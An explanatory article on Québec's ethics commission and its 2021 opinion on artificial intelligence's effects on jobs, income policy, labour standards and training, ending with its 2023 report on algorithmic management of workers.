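# Québec's ethics commission on artificial intelligence, work and training

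## The Commission's question and its evidence on jobs, 2019 to 2021

The Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie (CEST, or the Commission) is a public body that advises the government of Québec on the ethics of science and technology. In June 2021 it published *Les effets de l'intelligence artificielle sur le monde du travail*, an opinion on how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect work and social justice in the province. The opinion contains eleven recommendations and one reminder, on matters such as income support, taxes, labour standards and training. Most of them depend on how the Commission read the evidence on how many jobs AI would eliminate, how many it would only change, and which workers the changes would harm.

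The Commission has existed since 2001. The government appoints its thirteen members, who come from university and industrial research, ethics, professional practice and civil society. All but the president normally serve without pay. A small secretariat does most of the research and writing. According to the Commission's *Rapport annuel de gestion 2024-2025* (2025), the secretariat had six ethics advisers that year and the whole Commission spent about $816,000. By law the Commission answers questions from the minister responsible for the economy and may also take up subjects on its own initiative. It may publish its conclusions after informing the minister. The articles that govern it do not oblige the minister to follow its advice.

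### From two groups of issues to one

The Commission published opinions on high-frequency trading and smart cities before it took up the subject of work. Its members approved a reflection paper on AI and the world of work on 8 February 2019, according to its *Rapport annuel de gestion 2018-2019* (2019). The accompanying infographics, *Les effets de l'IA sur l'emploi* and two companion sheets, show the range of questions the paper covers: who should profit from the value that AI generates, what to do with people who lose their jobs, whether labour law needs modernising, how to protect workers' privacy, and who gets to set working conditions.

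The Commission sorted such issues into two groups. One concerned how the value that AI creates is distributed. The other concerned how work is organised, for instance with software that assigns tasks, analyses employees' moods or helps to pick job candidates. The Commission kept mainly to distribution in its 2021 opinion, explaining that the two groups call for different expertise and that distribution seemed more pressing. It therefore asked its working committee only to recommend changes to public policy so that the introduction of AI into work would favour greater distributive justice, meaning fairness in how a society shares out benefits, risks and burdens.

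The mandate's distinction is not entirely clear-cut, because a system that hands out tasks by the piece both organises work and determines what a worker earns that week. The Commission knew that it was leaving something out and resolved to study the organisation of work separately. It formed a second committee early in 2021, and that project led to its 2023 report on algorithmic management, the use of software to recruit, assign, monitor or evaluate workers.

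Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher at Université Laval, presided over the Commission at the time, and David Rocheleau-Houle, one of its ethics advisers, researched and wrote the text. The members adopted it on 9 April 2021. On 17 June Maclure sent it to Éric Girard, then minister of finance and minister of the economy and innovation, who was a convenient addressee because the opinion deals extensively with redistribution.

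Guillaume Chicoisne, a scientific adviser at the Montréal data-science institute IVADO, chaired the working committee, with the economist Bernard Sinclair-Desgagné as co-chair until February 2020. Of the nine outside members, seven were professors, in fields that included economics, taxation, political science and industrial relations. The other two were a doctoral student and a second adviser from IVADO. The membership list includes no union or employer representative.

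Unions instead reached the Commission through written submissions. SCFP (2020), a public-sector union with nearly 122,000 members in Québec, submitted observations to the Commission's consultation on 6 March 2020. FTQ (2020), a Québec union federation, wrote a brief on AI and work, dated the same day, that cited the 2019 reflection paper. A written submission is a weaker position than a seat on the committee, which is a little awkward given that the opinion recommends that workers take part in decisions about technology.

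### Five estimates of the jobs at risk

The Commission defined automation as the use of technology to carry out a task that a person used to do, or that no person could do. This definition deliberately covers much more than AI. In its 2021 opinion, the Commission admitted that it could not always separate the effects of AI from those of other digital technologies, because the research it relied on does not separate them.

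The answers in that research differed widely. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published the first study, on the United States, online in 2013 and in print in 2017. Arntz and colleagues (2016) and Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) produced estimates for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The Commission also used two studies of Canada alone. Lamb (2016) reproduced Frey and Osborne's approach, and Frenette and Frank (2020) was written by two researchers at Statistics Canada, the national statistical agency.

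| Study | Jobs covered | Highly automatable | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | United States | 47% | none cited |
| Arntz and colleagues | 21 OECD countries | 9% | none cited |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | 32 OECD countries | 14% | 32% much changed |
| Lamb | Canada | 42% | 36% at low risk; 1% fully automatable |
| Frenette and Frank | Canada | 10.6% | 29.1% much changed |

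In the OECD work, "highly automatable" means an estimated automation risk above 70%. A risk between 50% and 70% means automation could change the job significantly.

The two Canadian rows describe the same labour market four years apart, yet Lamb's estimate of the share of jobs at high risk is about four times that of Frenette and Frank. The Canadian economy did not change that much between 2016 and 2020. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers rated. Frey and Osborne, and Lamb after them, scored each occupation as a whole, while the OECD researchers and Frenette and Frank worked from the tasks that individual workers do.

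In an example with invented numbers, a researcher studies 1,000 call-centre agents whose standard job description consists largely of answering routine questions. The researcher gives the occupation an automation risk of 80%, so all 1,000 agents count as highly automatable. The researcher then asks the agents what they actually do. Of the 1,000, 250 answer routine questions all day. The other 750 also settle billing disputes, calm angry customers and train new colleagues, which lowers their estimated risk to 55%. The share of highly automatable jobs falls from 100% to 25%, with no change in the assumptions about what the technology can do.

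The correction can also raise the estimate. In an occupation with a low average score, a few people with unusually repetitive jobs will cross the 70% line once a researcher looks at their tasks. Judging by the published figures, this increase is much smaller than the reduction from other occupations, which is a good reason to prefer the lower estimates, at least as descriptions of how much of people's work machines could do at the time.

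None of the five figures is a forecast of job losses, and the Commission said so explicitly about the highest estimate and the OECD ones. Frey and Osborne asked what work could in theory be automated, given the technology of their day and its foreseeable development. Whether an employer automates that work depends on how the system's price compares with that of labour, what the law allows, whether people are available to install it, and whether customers and staff will accept it. An employer may also automate because it cannot find workers, in which case nobody loses a job. Lamb put 42% of Canadian jobs at high risk but found that machines could take over only 1% entirely, so a job can be at high risk without disappearing.

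### The work that remains

The Commission concluded from this literature that AI would change the content of jobs more than their number. In most cases, AI would take over some of a worker's tasks and leave the rest. Some jobs would disappear, but the Commission saw no sign of massive losses in the short term. In the longer term, it expected new kinds of jobs to appear, as they had after earlier waves of technology.

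The Commission was still concerned, because new jobs may not appear in the same place or at the same time as the losses, and they will often require different skills. A laid-off cashier, for example, gains little from a vacancy for a data engineer in another city. The Commission quoted Frey's history of automation, *The Technology Trap* (2019), on how the short term could last a whole working life during the Industrial Revolution.

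A job can also get worse without disappearing. In one example from the 2021 opinion, a call centre uses chatbots for routine requests, and the staff concentrate on the complicated ones. That is an improvement for someone who likes solving problems. But a system may instead handle the interesting cases and leave the same person to check its answers or clean the data it needs. Both outcomes count as "changed content" in the statistics, so an estimate such as Nedelkoska and Quintini's 32% does not show whether the change is welcome.

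AI can also raise or lower pay. The Commission gave the example of radiologists, who are paid for each procedure. If software helps them read images faster but cannot take over the whole medical act, they can do more procedures in a day and earn much more. AI systems also create very repetitive work, such as sorting data into categories or marking objects in images.

Automation may also weaken the tie between worker and employer. Once a firm has divided a job into tasks and automated some of them, it may find it easier to give the rest to temporary workers or people on an online platform, and to pay them by the task. The Commission called these people atypical workers, its term for anyone without a permanent full-time job. It attributed the practice to digital technology in general and to particular business strategies, not to AI, but it worried that AI would help the practice spread.

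The Commission thought Québec's business structure might slow automation. Firms with fewer than 500 employees make up 99.8% of businesses in the province, and more than half of those have fewer than five employees. Many might find automation too expensive. The argument has some force, but these are shares of firms, not workers. They overstate the effect because a single large employer can automate the work of more people than hundreds of corner shops employ.

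### The amplifying effect

Frey and Osborne's study and both Canadian studies found that the least qualified and lowest-paid workers were the most exposed. Lamb listed retail salespeople, administrative assistants, food-service workers, cashiers and truck drivers as the occupations at greatest risk. Much of this work is routine, and the Commission expected routine tasks in stable surroundings to be automated first, though it recognised that deep learning was making it possible to automate less predictable tasks, such as driving.

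These people already have trouble finding stable work. This led to the 2021 opinion's central hypothesis, the amplifying effect, which is that AI would mostly strengthen inequalities already present in the labour market. In that market, qualified workers find good pay and conditions, and less qualified workers take the jobs that are left. The same reasoning extends to owners of capital. The Commission cited the economist Daniel Susskind's figures for 24 OECD countries, where productivity rose by 30% on average between 1995 and 2015 and wages by only 16%. The figures show the kind of trend that AI might reinforce, but they can't be evidence of AI's own effects because nearly all of the gap predates the systems that the Commission was writing about.

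The evidence on differences between men and women was more mixed. Women held only 24% of AI jobs in Canada, which suggests that men would gain more from growth in the field. But women made up 56% of Québec's university graduates in 2020, and an American study had found that women were the first to benefit from the growth of well-paid cognitive jobs. The Commission therefore described a wider gender gap as a risk rather than an observed effect.

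The Commission took a similar view of inequality as a whole. It was not certain that inequality would increase, but it saw good reasons to expect so. This is a sensible position for a body that has to advise before the data arrive, and it supports the Commission's choice to put the worst-off first. But the amplifying effect is hard to test as a scientific hypothesis, because AI would be one cause among many of any rise in inequality, and the Commission had already conceded that it could not cleanly separate AI from the rest of the digital economy. The hypothesis also depends on the assumption that the technology will mostly benefit qualified workers. The Commission acknowledged that some of these workers' jobs would change, but replied that they were better placed to adapt.

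### The premises after 2021

That reply depends a good deal on what AI systems can do. In 2021 the Commission assumed that they were narrow, meaning that each could do one fairly specific task and had to be retrained on other data before taking on a new one. Its example was a program that has learned to recognise cats and must be retrained to recognise dogs. This was a fair description of most AI in commercial use at the time.

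A general-purpose language model can now translate a contract, summarise a file, answer a customer and write a computer program from written instructions, without separate training for each task. According to its 2024-2025 annual report, the Commission published a joint opinion on generative AI in higher education in April 2024 with the Conseil supérieur de l'éducation, Québec's advisory council on education.

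As a result, some of the obstacles to automation described in 2021 are weaker. The Commission expected that some tasks would not be automated because too little data existed to train a system for them. This matters less when a firm can start from a model that someone else has trained. The small size of Québec firms also matters less, since a shop with four employees can subscribe to a service it could never have built. Legal limits, public acceptance and the difficulty of fitting a new tool into an existing workplace are still obstacles, and they are good reasons not to read a measure of technical capability as a count of lost jobs.

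The ranking of who is exposed looks less reliable. All five estimates predate the wide use of general-purpose models, and the Commission concluded from the literature that routine work would be automated first. Drafting, analysis and programming are not routine in that sense, and people with degrees do much of this work. Cashiers are no safer than before, but these workers are now exposed too. If employers use AI to replace some of their qualified staff, it could narrow certain pay gaps while widening the one between workers and owners, and "amplifying" would then describe only part of the effect.

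Three years after the opinion, researchers were still working out how to measure exposure. Mehdi and Frenette (2024) estimated the exposure of Canadian jobs to AI specifically in *Exposition à l'intelligence artificielle dans les emplois au Canada*. They labelled their results experimental and warned that the effects of technological change on the labour market are hard to predict. Frenette had also co-written the 2020 study that the Commission used. Exposure, like the earlier risk scores, describes the work that people do, and finding out whether they kept that work requires employment records.

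## The ethical argument and the measures on income and labour standards, June 2021

The Commission's ethical argument starts from the amplifying effect of AI, which makes the people who are already worst off the most likely to lose from it. The Commission concluded that governments should put these people first when deciding how to share the benefits and risks of automation.

The Commission held that this duty applies whatever the cause of a person's situation, because members of society depend on one another and have equal moral status. A cashier who turned down two offers of retraining before her shop installed automatic tills would still be owed help, even though many people would consider her partly responsible for losing her job. The Commission took no position on such questions of responsibility. Officials therefore do not have to sort the deserving poor from the undeserving, and nobody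 has to prove that they lost their job to an algorithm rather than to a recession or bad luck.

Fairness in this sense allows unequal shares. A person with a disability may need more than others, and the Commission accepted that there are reasonable arguments for paying graduates more. It therefore needed a rule for distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable inequalities.

### The difference principle

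The American philosopher John Rawls proposed the difference principle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Under this principle, inequalities of income and wealth are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. Rawls combined it with equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, but the Commission mostly used it alone. The principle allows some people to become rich because the prospect of a reward can lead them to work, invent and take risks, which creates more wealth to share.

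The Commission illustrated the principle with an imaginary society of three people, x, y and z. Cases A, B and C in the table come from the Commission, and case D is an invented addition. The last column shows each case's Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, towards 1, where one person has all the income. With three people, it cannot exceed 0.67.

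| Case | x | y | z | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 0 |
| B | $15,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 | 0.35 |
| C | $12,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 | 0.48 |
| D | $15,001 | $30,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.63 |

The move from A to B creates inequality, but it passes because x, the poorest person, gains $5,000. The move from B to C fails because x loses $3,000, even though the society's total income rises from $125,000 to $192,000 and y loses nothing.

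A society that went straight from A to C, though, would make x $2,000 richer, and the move would pass if the only test were whether the poorest person ends up better off. Rawls's test is stricter. He required inequalities to bring the *greatest* benefit to the worst-off, and x does better in B than in C. The stricter test is the useful one for AI policy, because a government can often show that the poor have a little more than they had ten years ago, but will find it harder to show that no other policy would have helped them more.

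Case D passes even the stricter test. Compared with B, x gains one dollar and z gains $920,000. The Commission admitted that the difference principle often reduces inequality in practice but does not guarantee a reduction. It also cited public health research on the harm done by very wide gaps, and named worse health, more crime and less trust between citizens as possible consequences. For these reasons it proposed tracking the level of inequality as well as the poverty rate.

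### Inequality in Québec

Single people in Québec have experienced a mild version of case D. According to the Commission's figures, the average income of the poorest tenth of them, after taxes and government transfers, rose from $10,600 in 1990 to $11,200 in 2017, in constant dollars. The average for the second-highest tenth rose from $46,600 to $58,400, so the ratio between the two groups increased from 4.4 to 5.2. For families, the ratio rose only from 4.0 to 4.2, which the Commission took as a sign that governments can limit inequality when they choose to.

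Comparing Québec with Canada as a whole supports that reading. In 2018, income before taxes and transfers was about as unequal in Québec as in Canada, with Gini coefficients of 0.434 and 0.428. After taxes and transfers, the coefficient was 0.283 in Québec and 0.303 in Canada, so public policy did more to reduce inequality in Québec. Poverty also fell there, as the share of people who could not afford a basic basket of goods and services went from 9.9% in 2010 to 7.9% in 2018.

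The Commission expected investors to be among the main winners from AI, which was one of the effects it feared, but these measures would be poor at detecting it. The ratio leaves out the richest tenth of the population, and the Commission set inequalities of wealth aside. It also noted that researchers criticise the Gini coefficient for reacting too strongly to changes in the middle of the income scale. A few very large fortunes could therefore grow without changing the indicators much.

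Income is also an incomplete measure of how well people can live. The Commission added the idea of a capability, which is a person's real, not merely legal, ability to do something. When borders are open, everyone is legally free to travel, but someone who cannot get time off work cannot go. Similarly, a $2,000 grant for a course does little for a laid-off worker who has trouble reading. The Commission therefore went on to recommend measures on training and workers' participation as well as income.

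### Finding out what AI is doing

In the first two of its eight recommendations on data, income and labour standards, the Commission asked the government to gather more information. Recommendation 1 is that the government work with the Institut de la statistique du Québec, the provincial statistics agency, to measure the current effects of AI on work and on vulnerable people. The Commission wanted records that follow employers and their employees over time, along with figures on vacancies, layoffs and on-demand work. It also wanted researchers at public institutions to have access to the raw data, with privacy protected.

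These records could show whether clerks in a given firm lost hours or pay. To link the loss to AI, the agency would also have to record which firms had adopted it and when. Regional detail would matter too. In the Commission's example, automation would hit a town that depends on making plastic containers much harder than a town with a varied economy. None of the Commission's recommendations deals specifically with regions, so better data would be the main help for a town that depends on one industry.

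Recommendation 2 calls for a review of public spending on AI. The Commission cited an estimate that the Canadian and Québec governments had invested $639 million in the field. It wanted Québec's ministry of the economy and innovation to analyse how such spending, and tax measures for AI, affected inequality and insecure work as well as productivity. The analysis would include whether the money created jobs or only moved them between parts of the economy. The recommendation asks a ministry to judge its own programmes, which is a weakness, but the Commission partly made up for this by asking the ministry to publish the results, at least for researchers.

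### What the work premium returns

Recommendation 4 is to increase the work premium if AI contributes to inequality and insecurity. The premium is a refundable tax credit for people with low earnings, so the government pays it even to those who owe no income tax. The Commission preferred measures that would help the worst-off without discouraging work, and the premium fits because only people with earnings receive it.

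In 2020 a single person could receive a work premium of at most $914 a year. The premium began to shrink at an income of $10,864 and disappeared at $20,005, which works out to a reduction of 10 cents for each additional dollar. The rate is unchanged in 2026, when a single person's premium peaks at $1,207 and falls by 10% of income above $12,808, according to *Crédit d’impôt remboursable attribuant une prime au travail* (2025), a guide from the Université de Sherbrooke's research chair in taxation and public finance (CFFP).

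Suppose a single office worker earned $20,005 in 2020 and received no premium. Software takes over some of her tasks, her employer cuts her hours, and her earnings fall to $15,000. She now earns $4,136 more than the point where the reduction begins, so her premium is the maximum minus $414, or $500. The premium replaces about 10% of the $5,005 she lost.

The Commission also wanted Québec to ask for an increase in the Canada Workers Benefit, a similar federal credit. With the 2020 parameters listed by TaxTips.ca, a tax information site, the federal credit would give the same worker about $1,000 more after the cut in her hours. The two credits together would cover roughly 30% of her loss.

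The Commission suggested raising both the maximum premium and the rate at which it builds up. That would make low-paid people better off, but it would not make the premium better insurance against lost income. With a maximum of $1,828, twice the actual one, and the same reduction rate and starting point, the office worker would have received $914 before the cut and $1,414 after it, still a difference of $500. To cover more of the loss, the government would have to reduce the premium faster as income rises, which would leave people with less of each extra dollar they earned.

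When people with very low earnings start to earn less, the premium shrinks too, which makes their loss slightly worse. In 2020 it grew by about 10.8 cents for each dollar earned above $2,400, up to the maximum. If a single person's earnings fell from $10,864 to $5,000, the premium would have fallen from $914 to about $281. Someone who lost all paid work would have received no premium.

The general premium also missed many people who worked full time for low pay. Québec's minimum wage was $12.50 an hour until the end of April 2020 and $13.10 afterwards (Godbout and St-Cerny, 2020, *Travailler au salaire minimum au Québec et incitation au travail*). At 35 hours a week, that comes to about $23,500 for the year, which is too much for a single person to qualify, though a larger premium exists for people with severe limits on their ability to work. Doubling the maximum would have extended the general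 premium to incomes of $29,144 and brought these workers in, so the Commission had a good reason to want an increase. The government had already begun one, announcing in December 2017 that the build-up rate for households without children would rise in stages from 9% to 11.6% by 2022 (CFFP).

A larger premium risks benefiting employers. If the government tops up low earnings, a firm can offer low wages or a few hours a week and still find staff. The Commission therefore wanted any increase in the premium to come with a higher minimum wage and measures to encourage full-time jobs.

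### Income support and the rejection of a basic income

Because the premium does not help people without work, the Commission recommended increasing income support programmes (Recommendation 5) and advised against any cut in help for the worst-off. It was particularly concerned about people living alone, many of whom were below the poverty line. More generally, it recommended both universal and targeted measures against inequality and insecurity (Recommendation 3), whatever the outcome of the debate on a guaranteed minimum income.

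The Commission itself opposed a universal or unconditional form of that income, often called a basic income. Supporters mainly justify a basic income by predicting that AI will eliminate a great many jobs, which the Commission thought improbable for the time being. It also knew of no convincing evidence that such a payment would benefit a society with a fairly strong safety net, and it feared that Québec might have to give up existing protections to introduce one. Finally, it argued that a payment large enough to help the poorest substantially would be too expensive, and that a small one would not solve the problem.

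CFFP puts the cost of the work premium at $324 million for 2025 and the number of claimants at 318,850 in 2022. Paying each of those claimants $12,000 a year instead would cost about $3.8 billion, and a universal payment would cost more because it would also go to everyone else.

On cost, the Commission relied on a committee of experts that reported to the Québec government in 2017. *Leçons tirées des travaux du Comité d'experts sur le revenu minimum garanti* (Cousineau, 2019) lists its three members, including the economist Raquel Fonseca, who later sat on the Commission's working committee. CJAD 800's *Experts say welfare needs a boost, hold off on minimum wage increase* quotes the committee's finding that the least needy gained the most, even in simulations where no one was worse off. At best, this resembles case D, in which the poorest lose nothing but would benefit more if the government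 targeted the same money at them.

The Comité d'experts sur le revenu minimum garanti was not hostile in principle to a guaranteed minimum income. In announcing its final report, it called for a major increase in the work premium and said that two of its recommendations could lead to a more complete guaranteed income later.

Supporters of a guaranteed income can also make their case without predicting mass unemployment. According to CJAD 800, they argue that it would give security to the growing number of people in precarious and part-time jobs. The Commission worried that AI would help such jobs spread, so it could hardly dismiss this argument as speculative. The argument answers the Commission's first objection but does not address the cost.

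The choice of the work premium and the rejection of a basic income therefore both depend heavily on the premise that mass job loss is unlikely, because a credit tied to earnings helps only people who have earnings. If AI mostly eliminated whole jobs instead of reducing hours, the premium would miss the people the Commission most wanted to protect. A payment that does not depend on work would then be much more attractive, although it would be no cheaper.

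### New taxes, but not on robots

In Recommendation 6, the Commission proposed revising tax policy to pay for more redistribution if it becomes apparent that AI-related automation is making inequality and insecurity worse. The Commission thought Québec already taxed wages substantially and progressively, so it suggested looking first at taxes on inheritances or higher sales taxes. Because sales taxes weigh most heavily on the poor, who spend a larger share of their income, it insisted on compensating them through existing tax credits.

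Inheritance and sales taxes are odd priorities for the Commission, given that it expects investors to do well. An inheritance tax applies to large fortunes, but only when the owner dies, and a sales tax collects little from money that people reinvest. The Commission did not list higher taxes on profits or capital gains among its priorities.

The Commission considered a robot tax but rejected it. One version would tax a firm on the income a worker would have earned doing the machine's job. Another would apply sales taxes to the activities of intelligent robots. The Commission objected that such a tax could slow innovation and productivity, leaving less wealth to redistribute. It added that the tax would single out AI and robots when other technologies also automate work, and would penalise tools that help workers as well as those that replace them.

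The Commission named the tax scholar Xavier Oberson as a supporter of a robot tax but did not set out the case for one. The best argument is probably that it would make the tax system neutral between workers and machines. When a firm employs a person, the government collects income tax on the wages and the firm pays social contributions. If a machine takes over the work, the government loses that revenue, although it may recover some through taxes on the firm's profits. The existing system can therefore favour a machine that is no more productive than the worker it replaces.

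That is a serious reply to the objection that a robot tax would distort business decisions, but it does not settle what counts as a robot. A tax office would have to decide whether a spreadsheet, a chatbot and a self-service till qualify, and how many workers each replaces. Tax inspectors would find it at least as hard as the Commission did to separate AI from other digital technology. A broader tax on profits would avoid the need to make these distinctions.

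### Two recommendations without a trigger

Of the eight recommendations, only 4 and 6 depend on AI actually making things worse. The Commission considered the possibility of greater inequality enough to justify Recommendation 5, on income support. It did not say in the opinion what evidence would bring the two conditional measures into force. It also set no threshold or date, and named nobody to make the decision.

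The Commission could have used its own indicators and said, for example, that the government should raise the premium if the income ratio for single people passed 5.5. Even then, a minister could accept the figure but attribute it to rents, interest rates or a trade dispute. Recommendation 4 applies only if AI contributes to the increase, and the Commission had already conceded that AI's contribution is hard to isolate.

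The condition also fits badly with the Commission's ethical argument. If society should help the worst-off whatever the cause of their situation, it is hard to see why a larger work premium should wait for proof that AI is the cause. The Commission's role partly explains the condition, since it advises on science and technology and deliberately confined its conclusions to AI and automation. But it also urged decision-makers to try to prevent harm, which a measure that starts only after inequality has grown cannot do.

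### Protection for atypical workers

In the case of atypical workers, the Commission avoided this difficulty by recommending that they be protected without waiting to see whether AI made their situation worse.

Recommendation 7 concerns employment insurance, which the federal government runs, so Québec can only ask for changes. The Commission wanted the province to press for wider eligibility and automatic coverage of atypical workers, including those on platforms. One option was to make permanent the Canada Recovery Benefit, a pandemic programme due to end on 25 September 2021. The Commission added that atypical workers would have to contribute, because employees and their employers pay for the existing scheme and free coverage for others would be unfair to them. It did not say how this would work for a driver whose platform denies being an employer.

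That dispute also underlies Recommendation 8, to modernise labour standards so that they protect atypical workers. Companies such as Uber generally treat their drivers as self-employed, which leaves them without the minimum protections of employees. Drivers in Ontario were arguing at the time that they were employees, and the Commission wanted Québec's law to settle the question. A driver who objects to a platform's rates has little bargaining power alone. The Commission also wanted all workers to have access to collective representation, whatever their status.

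The Commission did not want to abolish atypical work, since some people choose it for its flexibility. It saw an ethical problem mainly where people take such work because they can find nothing better. It therefore leaned towards separate rules for each sector, an approach that a Québec working group on the collaborative economy had suggested in 2018, with the province's legal status for artists as a possible model. Rules written for drivers could give them protection and a collective voice without forcing them into ordinary employment. But workers in sectors without such rules would have to wait for them.

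## Training, workers' say and surveillance, 2021 to 2023

The last three of the Commission's eleven recommendations concern training and workers' participation. Better income support and labour standards protect people once AI has changed or eliminated their work, but the Commission also wanted to help people adapt to the change and have some influence over it.

The 2021 opinion uses the French term *formation professionnelle*, which is ambiguous in Québec. In the school system, it refers to a vocational track at secondary level that prepares students for trades such as welding and hairdressing. The Commission used it to mean worker training in general, inside or outside the firm, including retraining for a different occupation. This covers both a two-day course on new accounting software and a year spent learning another trade.

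### Who gets the training

Nedelkoska and Quintini's 2018 study, which the Commission used for one of its estimates of jobs at risk, also found that most training goes to workers who have better qualifications and face less risk of automation. A cashier, for example, is less likely than an engineer to get help preparing for a new occupation, despite being more likely to need one.

This can happen even if no employer means to be unfair. A firm trains people when it expects to earn back the cost, and it can expect a larger return from training an engineer who will use a new tool for ten years than a clerk whose tasks it may soon automate.

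A public subsidy can reproduce the same pattern. Consider a hypothetical firm with 50 analysts at low risk of automation and 50 clerks at high risk, where 30 analysts and 10 clerks take a course each year. If the government pays the same $500 towards every course, it spends $15,000 on the analysts and $5,000 on the clerks, so three-quarters of the money goes to the group that needs it less.

The Commission therefore treated training as a form of redistribution as well as a way to supply firms with skills. In Recommendation 9, it asked the government to create or improve targeted programmes to raise the qualifications of people who are working or looking for work, taking account of their different needs. With the same $20,000, the government in the example could offer 40 clerks $500 each.

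It might still attract only ten people. Besides those who have trouble reading, some clerks may never have used the software they would need to know for the course. Others may work evenings or not know which course would lead to a job. Because the Commission was concerned with capabilities, these obstacles led it to look beyond funding.

In the opinion's one reminder to the government, the Commission held that the government must continue to devote effort and resources to essential skills, such as reading and numeracy, and to digital skills. It presented this as part of the fight against inequality. This is a sensible priority, since a province could spend a lot on data science courses without helping anyone who struggles to read a timetable.

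In Recommendation 10, the Commission called on the government to open worker training to more people and ensure that they get career development support, including adequate information on available courses. It considered a personal training account and better access to career counsellors.

A training account has a clear advantage for atypical workers because the money belongs to the person rather than the job. A platform driver or a temp who changes firms every month could use it. But the analysts in the example would probably spend theirs sooner than the clerks. A counsellor can help workers choose a course, but not find the time to take it.

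The main weakness of both recommendations is that they don't require employers to give staff time off for courses. A single parent who works full time would have to study at night, however much money was in the account. The recommendations also set no budget or target.

### Which skills are worth learning

Career guidance is useful only if the counsellor has some idea of which jobs will last. In 2021 the Commission considered non-routine manual trades and creative work relatively sheltered from automation, so a counsellor could reasonably have told a 20-year-old choosing between plumbing and illustration that both were relatively safe.

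The advice on manual trades has held up better than the advice on creative work. In *Travail et IA*, De Serres and Marchand (2025) reviewed research on AI at work for the IRSST, Québec's occupational health and safety research institute. They cite a Canadian study that sorted jobs by exposure (how far AI could affect a job's tasks) and complementarity (how far AI is likely to help the worker instead of taking over).

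| Exposure to AI | Complementarity | Share of Canadian workers |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 31% |
| High | High | 29% |
| Low | High or low | 40% |

Construction is among the less exposed industries. Information and culture, finance, insurance and professional services are among those that are highly exposed and where AI is less likely to complement workers. The "information and culture" category includes telecommunications companies as well as creative work, but writing and illustration are hard to call sheltered when a general-purpose model can produce a usable draft of either in seconds. Teaching and health care are also highly exposed, but AI is more likely to assist workers in those fields.

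The Commission still had reason to give priority to low-paid workers. De Serres and Marchand also cite an estimate from the Institut du Québec, a research institute, that about 810,000 people, or 18% of the province's workforce, work or seek work in 96 occupations vulnerable to automation. Most are in sales and services, such as cashiers and restaurant servers. Administrative assistants and accounting auditors are also at risk.

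Restaurant work is vulnerable according to one study and relatively sheltered according to the other, partly because the Institut du Québec counts robots as well as AI, while the exposure index covers only AI. A counsellor who hands out a list of "safe" occupations should at least know which technologies the list takes into account.

Automation may also keep young people entering qualified jobs from gaining experience. An experienced translator can correct a machine's draft because she spent years producing her own. If the firm now gives all first drafts to software, a beginner may never get that practice, even though the occupation scores well on complementarity. Recommendation 9 is broad enough to cover a young graduate like this, but a programme to raise qualifications does little for someone who has the diploma and lacks experience. A paid apprenticeship would suit that person better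 than another course.

### A voice in technological change

Training helps workers adapt to decisions others have made. The Commission also asked who should make those decisions. It treated this as a question of justice at work, meaning fairness in decision-making about work and in the power relations behind it. A firm that paid its staff well and retrained all of them could still be unjust in this sense if it never consulted them.

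The answer depends partly on what a firm is for. On the shareholder view, managers should run it in its owners' interest, within the law. Workers agree to a wage and can leave, while owners risk their capital and so get to decide which machines to buy. On the stakeholder view, managers must also consider others their decisions affect, including employees, customers and the surrounding community. Someone who has worked in one warehouse for 20 years also has a lot at stake in the firm, and may find it much harder to leave than an investor who can sell shares quickly.

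The Commission held only that workers affected by a technological change should have a say in it, a position that did not require settling this dispute. Even a manager who cares only about profit has a reason to agree, because workers usually know things about their jobs that a software supplier does not. A nurse, for instance, can point out that a scheduling system leaves no time for washing hands between patients.

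The position is easy to accept partly because it requires little of employers, who can listen to the nurse and still install the system unchanged. A voice could also mean a right to information before the employer signs the contract, a right to negotiate its terms or a right to refuse. Each of these rights gives workers more power than the one before, and gives the employer more reason to object that consultation will delay a useful investment or reveal its plans to competitors.

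In Recommendation 11, the Commission asked the government to encourage practices that support workers' participation in technological change, and to assess whether to recognise rights to participate. The government could do both without changing any law, for example by publishing a guide to good practice, commissioning a study and concluding that no new right was necessary.

This is more cautious than Recommendation 8, which called for every worker to have access to collective representation. The two would work better together, because a union or association can speak for workers but cannot do much about a system that management has already bought. The Commission had some reason to be cautious, though, since it had deliberately left the organisation of work for its next project.

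### Questions left over from 2021

The 2021 opinion briefly discusses ethical problems that AI raises in any field, which the Commission described as important but not its main subject. Several of the examples come from personnel management. In one, a company uses an algorithm to set pay rises. If the past data favour men, the algorithm may give men larger rises. Collecting better data would not solve this problem if the existing data accurately record an unfair practice.

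In another example, a system advises a manager not to hire a candidate. Deep learning systems combine so many factors that people often cannot reconstruct how the systems reached a result. The manager then cannot check whether the advice rests on good reasons or on a discriminatory pattern, and cannot give the candidate a useful explanation. The manager still formally makes the decision, but may just follow the advice if there are 300 applications to review in one afternoon.

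The Commission also warned that removing names from data offers limited protection, because researchers can sometimes identify people again by combining databases. This is even easier in a workplace. If only one person in the office works the night shift, for example, colleagues can tell which keystrokes are that person's even in a table without names.

Two related questions remained open in 2021: how to treat software that assigns tasks, and what to do about data that employers collect without workers' explicit consent. Asking for consent would only partly solve the second problem, because an applicant who needs the job can hardly refuse.

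### The 2023 report on algorithmic management

The Commission released its second report, *La gestion algorithmique de la main-d'œuvre : analyse des enjeux éthiques*, on 15 November 2023. The Commission's *Rapport annuel de gestion 2023-2024* (2024) defines algorithmic management as the use of any computer algorithm, whether or not it is based on AI, to support or automate decisions about supervising and coordinating staff, including setting targets and schedules.

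The word "including" removes the need to separate AI from other digital technology. A simple program that cuts the hours of anyone who scores below 80% is algorithmic management whether or not it learns from data, and the difference matters little to a worker who loses a shift.

The Commission accepted that these tools could improve productivity and efficiency. It named four main kinds of risk:

- wider gaps in power and information between employers and workers
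- more intensive surveillance
- discriminatory decisions
- less autonomy and well-being for workers

The risks reinforce one another. In a warehouse, for example, a handheld scanner may show a worker which item to fetch, which route to take and how many seconds she has. This reduces her autonomy because she no longer plans her own round. The scanner also records every pause, so her supervisor knows far more about her work than she knows about the formula used to rate it. If slow walking lowers her rating, the formula may also unintentionally disadvantage pregnant workers or people with disabilities.

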